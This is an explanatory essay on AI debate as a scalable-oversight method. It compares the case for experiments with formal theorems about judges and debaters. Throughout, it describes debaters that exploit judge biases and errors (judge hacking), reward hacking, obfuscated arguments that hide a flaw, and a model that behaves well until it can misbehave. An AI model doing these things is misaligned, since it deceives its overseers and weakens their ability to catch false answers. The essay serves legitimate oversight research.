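# The case for experiments over formal theory in AI debate research

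## What is AI debate, and why do researchers disagree on how to study it?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each earns its reward by winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not find the right answer alone could still tell which side had the stronger argument, and that models trained this way would learn to answer honestly.

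The proposal responds to a weakness in how developers train language models. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a city official who knows no chemistry has to reward the better of two eighty-page reports that a model has written on keeping lead out of the drinking water. Both are fluent and full of references, but one relies on a trial that does not apply to this city's water. The official misses this and rewards whichever report reads better, so the training yields more reports that read well. Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments at New York University (NYU), gives a similar example in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, in which someone asks for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation and cannot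 check it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people score a model's outputs, does not solve this problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance.

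Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what a supervisor can still do as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate an easy task themselves. When a task is too hard to demonstrate, they may still recognise a good result, such as a backflip by a simulated robot they could never control. On harder tasks still, they need help to see what is wrong with an answer. The helper's objection may also be wrong, so someone else must be able to challenge it. Repeating this step leads to a debate between two capable parties, which stops when the judge has enough to decide.

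### One debate, step by step

A debate over the water report might take a form common in recent training experiments, in which one model, the proposer, offers an answer and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks it.

1. **Question.** The official asks how the city should keep lead out of its water.
2. **Answer.** The proposer writes a report recommending that the city add phosphate, and cites a trial in which this worked.
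3. **Critique.** The critic objects that the trial on page 61 used much less acidic water than the city's.
4. **Rebuttal.** The proposer replies that a second trial, on page 64, used water as acidic as the city's.
5. **Verdict.** The judge looks up two acidity figures, finds that they do not match, and rules for the critic.
6. **Reward.** The critic's score goes up and the proposer's goes down, and the training algorithm adjusts the model accordingly.

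The official in this invented case still knows no chemistry, but the exchange has reduced eighty pages to a comparison of two numbers. The scoring in step 6 can be finer than a win or a loss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), a judge model voted eight times on every exchange. Each side's score was its share of the votes, so if six went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One side could gain only if the other lost the same amount.

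The 2018 version is more symmetrical. Both agents state an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one who gave the most useful true information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice argues that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A full justification of the answer would cover every point and counterpoint, including the beaches and the weather in February, but a debate follows a single line through them. If both players are strong, that line holding up is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who could not find a good move can still count the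 score at the end. They also proved a theorem, by analogy with computational complexity, about how hard a question such a game could settle if both sides played perfectly.

With real judges and real models, the proposal depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper says that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. It is true in the water case because the dispute comes down to figures that the official can look up. If the critic's objection had depended on reaction chemistry, or if a baseless objection had sounded just as good, the official would again have had to guess.

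In the original game, neither agent has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. The 2018 paper presented this as a safety advantage, but its own small experiment assigned one debater the wrong answer, as do many later experiments. This guarantees a disagreement to study.

### Debate as a way of training

The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" proposes debate as a way to train models, though people also ask finished chatbots to argue and then make up their own minds. The paper notes that "at test time it suffices to stop after step 2", the point where the agents have stated their answers. An official who used a model trained by debate would therefore receive only a report. The critic and the judge would have done their work beforehand, over many practice debates in which careless or dishonest reports lost. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting can imitate the procedure, but that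 the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

This affects what an experiment should measure. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict is correct, while proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. An experiment that only prompts models to argue can show whether debate helps a judge, but it cannot show whether training models through debate improves their answers, which is the promised benefit.

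Training for debate normally uses self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model with different instructions for each role, splitting every training batch roughly evenly between proposer and critic. Irving and colleagues took the idea from programs that had mastered Go and chess by playing themselves. Self-play supplies an opponent that improves as the player does, and it keeps the two sides evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. Irving and colleagues said they knew of no theory showing that self-play settles into optimal play, in which each side always makes the best move available. They could imagine a cycle in which both agents learn honesty and forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then one goes back to lying and wins.

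Human judges are too slow and expensive for the number of debates that training requires, so a model usually does the judging. Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The alternative is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the output with an answer key. This works for competition mathematics but not for the water report, which has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues still tested debate on mathematics, but they hid the key from the training process and used it only to measure how well training was working. Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that the big laboratories probably already train on models' critiques of their own work when a task has no clean answer, though he was not certain.

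Any judge makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. This leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring, so its score rises while its work stays the same or gets worse. In the same interview, Irving gave the example of a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a good player. When a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right, researchers call it judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe it as a danger for human judges as well, since a capable system could learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. A critic is supposed to protect the judge by exposing a polished but false report. But the critic is also rewarded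 for winning, and an alarming but baseless objection may work as well as a valid one.

### Measuring oversight with today's models

To test whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, the judge talks to one expert, who argues unopposed for one answer. In their version, a coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, deliberately adding the dishonesty that ordinary training might produce. They acknowledged that the comparison is harsh, since a model trained on human feedback may well be right more than half the time. Some later studies use open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. Beating a consultant forced to lie half the time is therefore weaker evidence for debate than beating one that was free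 to choose. In training experiments, the corresponding baseline is a proposer that faces the judge with no critic.

Supervision is hard to score on problems that no human can check. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. If a method brings non-experts up to the experts' standard, that is some reason to trust it later on tasks where there are no experts to ask.

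Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with existing answer keys in place of experts. They asked people to answer difficult exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. The assisted participants beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points and improved on their own unaided scores by as much as 36 points. The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person did better unaided than the model and so didn't count as a non-expert under the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same scheme to software planning. A user without development expertise guides a model as it writes a product document, and an outside expert evaluates the document.

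Debate researchers often create the gap between judge and debaters by hiding information from the judge, which is called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short verified quotations they chose to reveal. Irving and colleagues had earlier used pictures of handwritten digits because the language models of the time were too weak to debate, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Their judge, a small image classifier, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit it had to name in advance, the judge chose the true digit on 88.9% of the images.

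Hiding a text or a picture from the judge is easy and leaves no doubt about the right answer, but, as the 2018 paper acknowledged, it gives debaters an advantage in knowledge rather than reasoning. A debater who has read the story can settle a dispute by quoting it, while one who only reasons better has nothing comparable to show. Carro and colleagues instead had a stronger model argue before weaker models and before people without expertise in the subject, with no hidden text.

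### The disagreement

Researchers can study AI debate by defining a judge and two debaters mathematically and proving what would happen if the debaters played as well as possible. They can also have real models debate, or train them to, and measure how often the judge reaches the correct answer. Researchers disagree about which method to prioritize. Those who favor experiments point out that the proofs concern ideal judges and perfect debaters, neither of which exists. Theorists reply that the experiments concern today's models, while the worry is about much stronger ones.

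Few of the researchers involved want only theory or only experiments. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that much of the work ahead was empirical but that further theory would also be valuable, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we should take both of those bets." Jonah Brown-Cohen, the lead author of two of the main theoretical papers on debate, is also an author of the DeepMind training study. Some of the sharpest criticism of the theory comes from theorists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work mostly analysed the game for a judge the debaters already know and largely ignored that debate is a training procedure. They point out that a winning strategy for the honest side may exist without any learner ever finding it. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* proposes that theorists would have to show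 that debaters are honest at any equilibrium of the game, and experimenters would have to show that training had reached one.

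## What is the argument for putting experiments first, and who makes it?

The people who favour experiments make their case in papers, talks, interviews and forum posts, and they rarely set it out in steps. Put together from those places, it goes roughly like this:

1. The theorems about debate hold only for idealised players.
2. The failures that decide whether debate works come from real judges, real models and real training.
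3. Running the system exposes those failures sooner than analysis does.
4. Each failure that turns up suggests a fix, and researchers can test the fix.

So the next researcher, and the next dollar of computing, should go to experiments.

This claim is about what research to add, so someone could accept it and still think that theory has been the more important half of the work to date. It also depends on costs, which the four premises leave out. A theorist mostly needs a salary, while a training run large enough to be conclusive may need a lot of hardware and many paid judges.

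### Ideal players and real ones

Hardly anyone disputes that the theorems describe idealised players, and theory-led researchers make the same point when they list what is missing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines an argument that a system trained by debate would be safe, and identifies the gaps in that argument. According to the sketch, debate would give a model the right incentives if researchers could add a guarantee that training explores the strategies that matter, a solution to obfuscated arguments (long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate), and good human input. The institute then bases a research agenda on these gaps. An experimenter would recognise the same gaps, but would start from a running system and see which one causes trouble first.

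A theorem that covered a judge who makes realistic errors and the kind of debaters that training produces would refute the premise about idealised players. Lechner and colleagues' work on whether a learner can find the honest strategy is a step toward such a theorem.

It is harder to establish that the decisive failures come from real judges, models and training. Julian Michael argued something close to this in the October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael concluded from the experiments up to then that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating." Making debate competitive would therefore take a lot of human feedback, and probably the kind of investment developers now put into RLHF. If that is right, a weak result from a small experiment is little evidence about debate, because a half-built RLHF system would have done badly too. Michael acknowledged that it is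 hard to find out cheaply whether the large investment would pay off.

Michael also pointed to a problem that optimal players would never face. Early in training, both debaters may give wrong answers. The judge still has to reward one of them, and researchers have not worked out how to make that reward move the model towards the truth.

In a later talk, Konstantinos Voudouris of the AI Security Institute showed that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI. Kenton and colleagues found that training against a judge model leads to judge hacking, and that adding an opponent reduces it. A theorem about an ideal judge could not have shown how large either effect would be.

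A failure that would persist even with a perfect judge would count against the premise, and obfuscated arguments come close to being one. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a dishonest debater who breaks an easy problem into many hard subproblems, so that the opponent cannot tell which one contains the flaw. A more careful judge would not help much, because nobody in the debate can say where the mistake is. The premise is therefore true of many failures, but some come from the rules of the debate.

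### Starting before the models are superhuman

For the first few years after 2018, researchers could run few experiments on AI debate. Anthropic (2023) was still asking whether models at the level of its Claude 2 could be used for debate research at all. Before then, researchers had to work with theory, human debaters or toy problems.

Bowman and colleagues had argued a year earlier that experiments on oversight could begin without waiting for superhuman systems. They conceded that current models differ in important ways from the ones that worry safety researchers, and that elaborate oversight of current models is often unnecessary and cumbersome. They also noted that researchers had proposed several oversight methods, including debate, but had not shown that any of them worked in practice.

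Their reason for starting anyway was that researchers can still discover their mistakes. The full version of sandwiching has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model until they are satisfied with it, and then experts grade the result. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the process. The city official from the water example would train a report-writing model by debate, decide that its reports were sound, and then hand them to chemists. If the chemists found a misused trial, the researchers would revise the debate procedure and try again. The goal is a method that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

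Debate suits this design unusually well because it gives a debater on the wrong side a reason to present the most compelling misleading case available. Bowman and colleagues point out that even a normally helpful and honest model will then behave like a capable, misaligned one. Researchers therefore get a realistic adversary without waiting for a model that deceives people of its own accord.

The paper claims only that this approach offers experience with "many (though not all)" of the challenges that stronger systems will bring. In its own experiment, participants could not retrain the model.

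Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, holds a broader version of the same view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) He explained it in an 80,000 Hours interview that Robert Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025 and that came out in June 2026. Shah expects many problems, including the difficulty of oversight, to appear early enough for researchers to study them and test solutions. He has in mind researchers studying what is going wrong now, roughly forecasting what will go wrong with the next few models, and applying fairly normal machine-learning methods to those problems.

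His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He told Wiblin it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might bring. That is a reason to doubt any safety argument meant to cover all future systems, and a debate theorem is appealing mostly because it might provide such an argument.

The approach relies on what DeepMind calls approximate continuity, the assumption that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour. If that holds, the next model's failures should resemble the current model's, and tests on the current model can help predict them. Shah does not assume that progress will be smooth in calendar time. He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, is likely eventually, but says the same systems could speed up this kind of safety research because it closely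 resembles ordinary AI research. That helps to explain why he isn't more worried about running out of time. But it is only a weak reason to prefer experiments to theory, since AI systems can speed up proofs as well.

Shah also raises a serious objection to the premise. His original worry was about superhuman models whose arguments people struggle to follow, and he says current systems are not like that. The success of alignment methods on today's models is therefore weak evidence about future ones. This is compatible with his confidence in finding problems early if failures carry over to stronger models better than successes do. A better debater will presumably fool any judge that a mediocre one can, and may also fool judges that the mediocre one can't.

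Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, reasons similarly. It began with tasks whose answers a program can check, because if debate training doesn't help there, it almost certainly won't help on tasks without such a check. These experiments can show fairly clearly that debate training doesn't work, but a positive result is provisional because the training may still fail on tasks a program can't check.

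A failure that first appears in models much stronger than today's would refute the claim that experiments find problems sooner. So would a model that behaved well until it had the power to misbehave. Shah accepts that safety methods must be robust to this possibility. Geoffrey Irving takes the opposing view here. A milder counterexample would be a failure that theorists predicted years before anyone could have produced it in a model.

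### From a failure to a fix

The argument seems strongest when an experiment has an obvious flaw. Michael's talk includes an example. In early 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became more accurate as debaters grew more skilled, but less accurate as consultants did. However, their judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, so its gullibility might have explained part of the contrast. Michael's group then trained a model to debate and a calibrated judge, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, and still found a benefit from debate. They published this follow-up in September 2024, seven months after the original study.

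Other failures are harder to diagnose. Also in 2024, researchers at DeepMind tried debate on exam questions with no hidden text, using a weaker model as the judge, and did not get positive results. The judge may have been too weak, the debaters too unskilled, or the questions unsuited to debate. Debate may also be a worse idea than it seems in theory. Researchers can't tell from this result alone what to fix.

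When the DeepMind team summarised its recent work that August, one critic argued that research that solved today's problems and got quick feedback would make AI safer. The critic pointed out that someone had thought of debate six years earlier and a community had built up expectations around it, but when somebody finally tried it, it did not work as expected. The critic acknowledged that models good enough to try it on may not have existed any sooner.

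A member of the team replied that they still basically believed the original theory and took the new results as a guide to what had to change for the experiments to match it better. They disagreed "fairly strongly" with the idea that researchers should "just hill climb on what works", because they saw strong theoretical reasons to continue with debate. Hill climbing means changing the set-up a little at a time and keeping whatever raises the score.

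The reply deserves weight because it comes from people who were running the experiments and were not defending theory for its own sake. In the same exchange, the team member said experiments reveal problems nobody would otherwise have thought of. Experimental work on future problems, such as the debate studies, could bring many of those benefits without losing sight of more advanced AI. They rejected making today's safety problems the team's main focus, which they guessed would slow its research by about a factor of ten.

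There is good reason to be wary of hill climbing. If short debates full of quotations give the highest judge accuracy with this year's models, that score does not show whether the advantage will last as debaters become more skilful. A theorem at least gives conditions under which an honest strategy keeps winning as the debaters improve. It therefore makes sense to move experiments towards those conditions, even if judge accuracy does not rise at once.

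In 2024, the DeepMind team was working on training its judge models to stand in better for human judges. Another step is to train the debaters. Shah told 80,000 Hours that debate looks "pretty pointless" without reinforcement learning, so he would have learned little about the method he cares about from a disappointing test with untrained debaters.

The danger in the DeepMind position is that any bad result could be blamed on a mismatch between the experiment and the theory, so no experiment could count against debate. To avoid this, the team would need to say in advance how closely an experiment must match the theory. Arcadia's remark about checkable tasks is a helpful commitment because it names a result that would be bad news for debate.

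Shah and Farquhar report that DeepMind moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a neural network, after applying them to practical tasks and finding mostly negative results. DeepMind has been more patient with debate, probably in part because of the theory behind it.

Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for the fourth premise, because theorists proposed a promising fix that would have been hard to find by trial and error. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to pick one claim to attack. Instead it assigns a probability to each claim, and the other side must say which probability is unreasonable. A dishonest debater that has hidden its error too well cannot do this. Shah and Farquhar say only that the protocol "makes progress" on the problem, and someone still has to test it with real models.

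Repeated failures that nobody could diagnose would count against the premise, as would fixes that worked with one judge or dataset but failed with the next. The record so far is mixed. Experiments have helped researchers find good fixes when the fault lies in a particular judge or in the training, but have been less helpful when it lies in the rules of the debate.

### A strong version and a moderate one

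The argument has a strong version and a moderate version, which are easy to confuse. In the strong version, theory has little left to add for now, and researchers should try things and keep what works. In the moderate version, researchers should use theory to choose the method and define a good test of it, and use the failures they find in experiments to decide what to work on next.

None of the researchers named here holds the strong version, though the critic of 2024 comes closest. Some of Shah's remarks, taken alone, seem to support it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an older interview, summarises him as more confident than many that AI researchers will fix problems as they come up, and less confident in safety proofs than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for mathematical work on alignment. In the interview with Wiblin, he advised outsiders to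 bring a solution, a metric or an evaluation if they want AI companies to use their research. He said companies would probably not use theory that only improves understanding, unless it dealt with a core problem.

But he called such theory good research that people should do, and said it could lead to better solutions later. His advice was about what busy companies will adopt. Shah expanded on this in a keynote at the London workshop in March 2026, arguing that theory has the most impact when it makes testable predictions, proposes concrete solutions and considers how much computing power a method needs. Prover-estimator debate meets much of that standard because it gives experimenters a specific set of rules to try. Shah belongs with the moderates because he is asking theorists for a different kind of theory.

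His team has put more weight on experiments since the 2024 exchange. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the group working on oversight was putting most of its effort into experiments on various forms of debate, "especially more recently". The wider team used to avoid work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, because it considered such work a poor guide to future risks. It now has a group that works on aligning current models, partly because it thinks they resemble the systems that will soon speed up AI research. But Shah and Farquhar also include theoretical work on debate in the same summary, and they do not withdraw the 2024 reply there.

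Bowman and colleagues hold a different moderate view, treating debate as one candidate method among several. Another is market making, in which a single model tries to produce the argument that will most change the judge's mind. Their outer loop ends with a conclusion about whether any method of a given type is good enough for the task. Researchers may choose debate for theoretical reasons but can still reject it because of experimental results, and Bowman and colleagues allow this more freely than the DeepMind reply does.

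Michael did not discuss the theorems in the 2024 talk, which is compatible with either version. But Michael did ask for a very large investment despite mixed results, which would be odd on experimental grounds alone. Part of Michael's reason was a known fault in the existing method, RLHF, which can reward models for misleading their evaluators.

Arcadia is the most explicit about wanting a new kind of research, and aims to build an "open, empirical science of debate training". It complains that public experiments have mostly tested whether debate helps a judge, with little work on debate as a source of reward. It worries that on questions that are hard to check, models will learn to be compelling faster than they learn to be accurate. The group says it will have succeeded if it can confidently answer questions such as when debate training is necessary, which form of debate is best for a given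 kind of task, and whether any claim about debate holds across different kinds of debate.

Good answers to those questions would amount to a theory of debate, though one that started from data. Arcadia's position is moderate too. It says it wants to bridge the gap between existing theory and practical alignment tasks, and it plans to look for protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims, a recurring idea in the theoretical work. Its first study covered only 28 questions in three domains, and the group says it cannot yet draw broad conclusions.

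Arcadia and Michael disagree about money. Michael expects debate to need resources that only a few organisations have. Arcadia wants to compare protocols cheaply before anyone pays for a training run, by sampling many outputs and keeping those the judge prefers. If Michael is right about the scale, these tests may reject a protocol that would have worked with enough human feedback. On Arcadia's view, a laboratory that skips them could spend heavily on training with a protocol whose faults would have shown up in an afternoon of sampling.

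## What do the formal results assume about judges and debaters?

The case for experiments starts from the claim that the theorems about debate hold only for idealised players. Whether this is a serious objection depends on what the theorems prove and where they rely on each idealisation.

The oldest of the formal results is the 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues. It uses two terms from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems seem far too slow to solve directly,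 such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which a debate of polynomially many moves reaches the right answer if both sides play optimally. A judge with modest resources could then settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone.

### From alternating moves to PSPACE

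The argument starts with a judge working alone, who can settle only problems that are feasible to solve directly. If a model may offer the judge one piece of evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku.

Now add an opponent. Alice makes a move x, Bob replies with y, and the judge applies a quick test H to the question q and the two moves. Alice can force a win exactly when

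∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some x for which the test comes out in her favour whatever y Bob chooses. Each further pair of moves adds another "there is" and another "for every", and the debate can settle harder problems. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues needed only a textbook result here, that one can write every PSPACE problem as a chain of this kind. Board games have the same structure: a player has a winning move if, for every reply, there is a further move that keeps the win.

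The theorem's obvious idealisation is optimal play, but it also assumes that one can choose the judge. A mathematician can design the judge, H, to suit the problem, whereas a laboratory has to use the people or models it has. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took it as a sign that the models and their training, rather than the supervisor, might limit debate.

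### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

Suppose Alice states the total of 1,024 numbers and Bob says it is wrong. The judge can look up any single number but has no time to add them all.

Alice must state the total of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her original total. If the original total was false, at least one of the new figures is false too. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. The disputed range shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then to 256, and after ten rounds it is a single number, which the judge looks up. In total, the judge does ten additions and one look-up.

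If Alice's total is wrong, Bob can follow the error down to the entry that exposes it, but if it is right, she can tell the truth at every step and he has no false half to find. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes below a very large number. The judge does some adding and subtracting, then checks whether one number is prime.

All this depends on Bob picking the right half. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's figure is false for exactly one half in each round, and that Bob independently picks the wrong half 5% of the time. One mistake loses the debate, because Alice's figure for the half he picked is true and she can be honest from then on. Bob reaches the false entry only if he picks correctly in all ten rounds, which happens in about 60% of debates (0.95^10). With a million numbers there are twenty rounds, and he succeeds about 36% of the time. To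 succeed in nine debates out of ten on the shorter list, he would need an error rate of about 1% per round.

Repeating the debate would fix much of this problem. An honest Alice never loses this game, so a single loss shows that Alice is lying, and in five debates Bob would catch the lie at least once about 99% of the time. But this works only if his errors are independent. If Alice has found a kind of claim that Bob always misjudges, he will make the same wrong choice in all five debates.

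### Doubly-efficient debate

Bob can find which half of a short list has a false total by adding up the numbers himself. He could not do that for the primes below a 300-digit number, but the 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, constructing a lie may take less computation than finding it, as in obfuscated arguments.

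*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. It considers a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement, and models that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. The honest debater can win with little more work than the computation itself requires (on the order of T log T), even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

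In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers, which makes it harder for a liar to keep a story consistent. Cross-examination is easy to arrange with language models, because one can query the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

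People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of their result in which the oracle's answers are partly random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the raters judge the study, and Alice wins only if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

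This version requires that the review's final conclusion not change much when the raters' probabilities shift a little. A number K measures how much it can change, and the number of times the judge must be consulted grows with the square of K. The method therefore saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. An argument in which small doubts accumulate over hundreds of steps would not meet this condition.

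The result still depends on several idealisations. A person with enough time must be able to verify the entire argument by reading it. The debaters must predict human answers very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate their ability. The raters' errors must also be random, and one of the paper's open problems is whether the result holds when people are reliably wrong about some set of questions.

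### Where language models depart from the assumptions

Together, the results above assume a judge who makes no errors or only random ones, debaters who play optimally, claims that can be broken into parts a person can check, and training that reaches an equilibrium. None of these assumptions holds for language models and the people who judge them.

Judges err in predictable directions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side's speeches exploited a particular human bias, for example by using professional-sounding jargon or running longer. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed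 at least one language-model judge, so the figure does not describe ordinary debates. But training a debater to win would also favour effective manipulations.

Models used as judges have biases. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that roughly 60 to 65% of the three best models' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

A debater can also turn scattered errors into systematic ones. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's mistakes were fairly random when the pixels were random, but when a liar chose some of the pixels, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. So a judge's low average error rate on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to how it will do once the debaters have learned where its errors are.

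Optimal play is just as unrealistic. An optimal debater would argue an assigned side equally well whether or not it believed that side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), language models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. This could help an honest debater if the model's beliefs are correct. But when the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona over the one they had previously favoured. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that only approximately optimal play was achievable. They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would still try to be honest, but admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

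The assumption that claims decompose holds for a sum, because each total depends only on the two below it. Irving and colleagues noted that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that the general case is unclear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post on using AI for safety research, identifies correlated evidence as a particular weakness of debate. In the water example, suppose the proposer cites twelve trials that all relied on the same faulty acidity meter. The critic might challenge any one trial and find its reasoning sound, although the twelve together provide little more evidence than one. A language model may also reach a correct answer by recognising a pattern, with no chain of steps that a person could follow, which leaves the doubly-efficient protocol with nothing to check.

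An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. The theorems mostly describe play at equilibrium and don't establish whether training reaches it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how debaters could reach it efficiently when the number of possible arguments is enormous. The method needs a subroutine that can search those arguments for good moves, and its guarantee applies to play averaged over all the rounds. A developer normally releases the model from the end of training, which may play quite differently from that average.

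The experimenters' premise therefore holds for these theorems. But theorists have been working on the same four assumptions, although none of the newer results drops all four at once. UK AISI describes its own debate programme as combining theory about training equilibria with evidence from training.

### How much must a judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the transcript and the question together, to decide a debate correctly. Its main theorem shows that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for essentially everything that debate can efficiently decide. For a question a million bits long, the paper estimates that the judge must read around twenty bits.

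The proof uses cross-examination again. Alice simulates the judge's procedure and writes down every intermediate result. Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, which is about log₂(m) + 3 bits for a procedure with m steps.

Twenty bits is therefore close to the minimum for a question that depends on all million bits. A more elaborate judging procedure needs more, about 43 for one with a trillion steps, but that is still few enough for a laboratory to have several people check every bit.

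The result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as in 2018, and a judge who applies an exact rule. A person cannot assess one bit of an argument about water chemistry without reading the sentences around it, so the figure does not translate directly into reading time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when debaters have limited computing power and whether debates between real language models show the same scaling. Experimenters could start on the language model question now.

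### Arguments that survive small errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) deals with Bob's difficulty in finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Its protocol requires Bob to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts of the argument, but not to know which part is false.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't qualify. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore also lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

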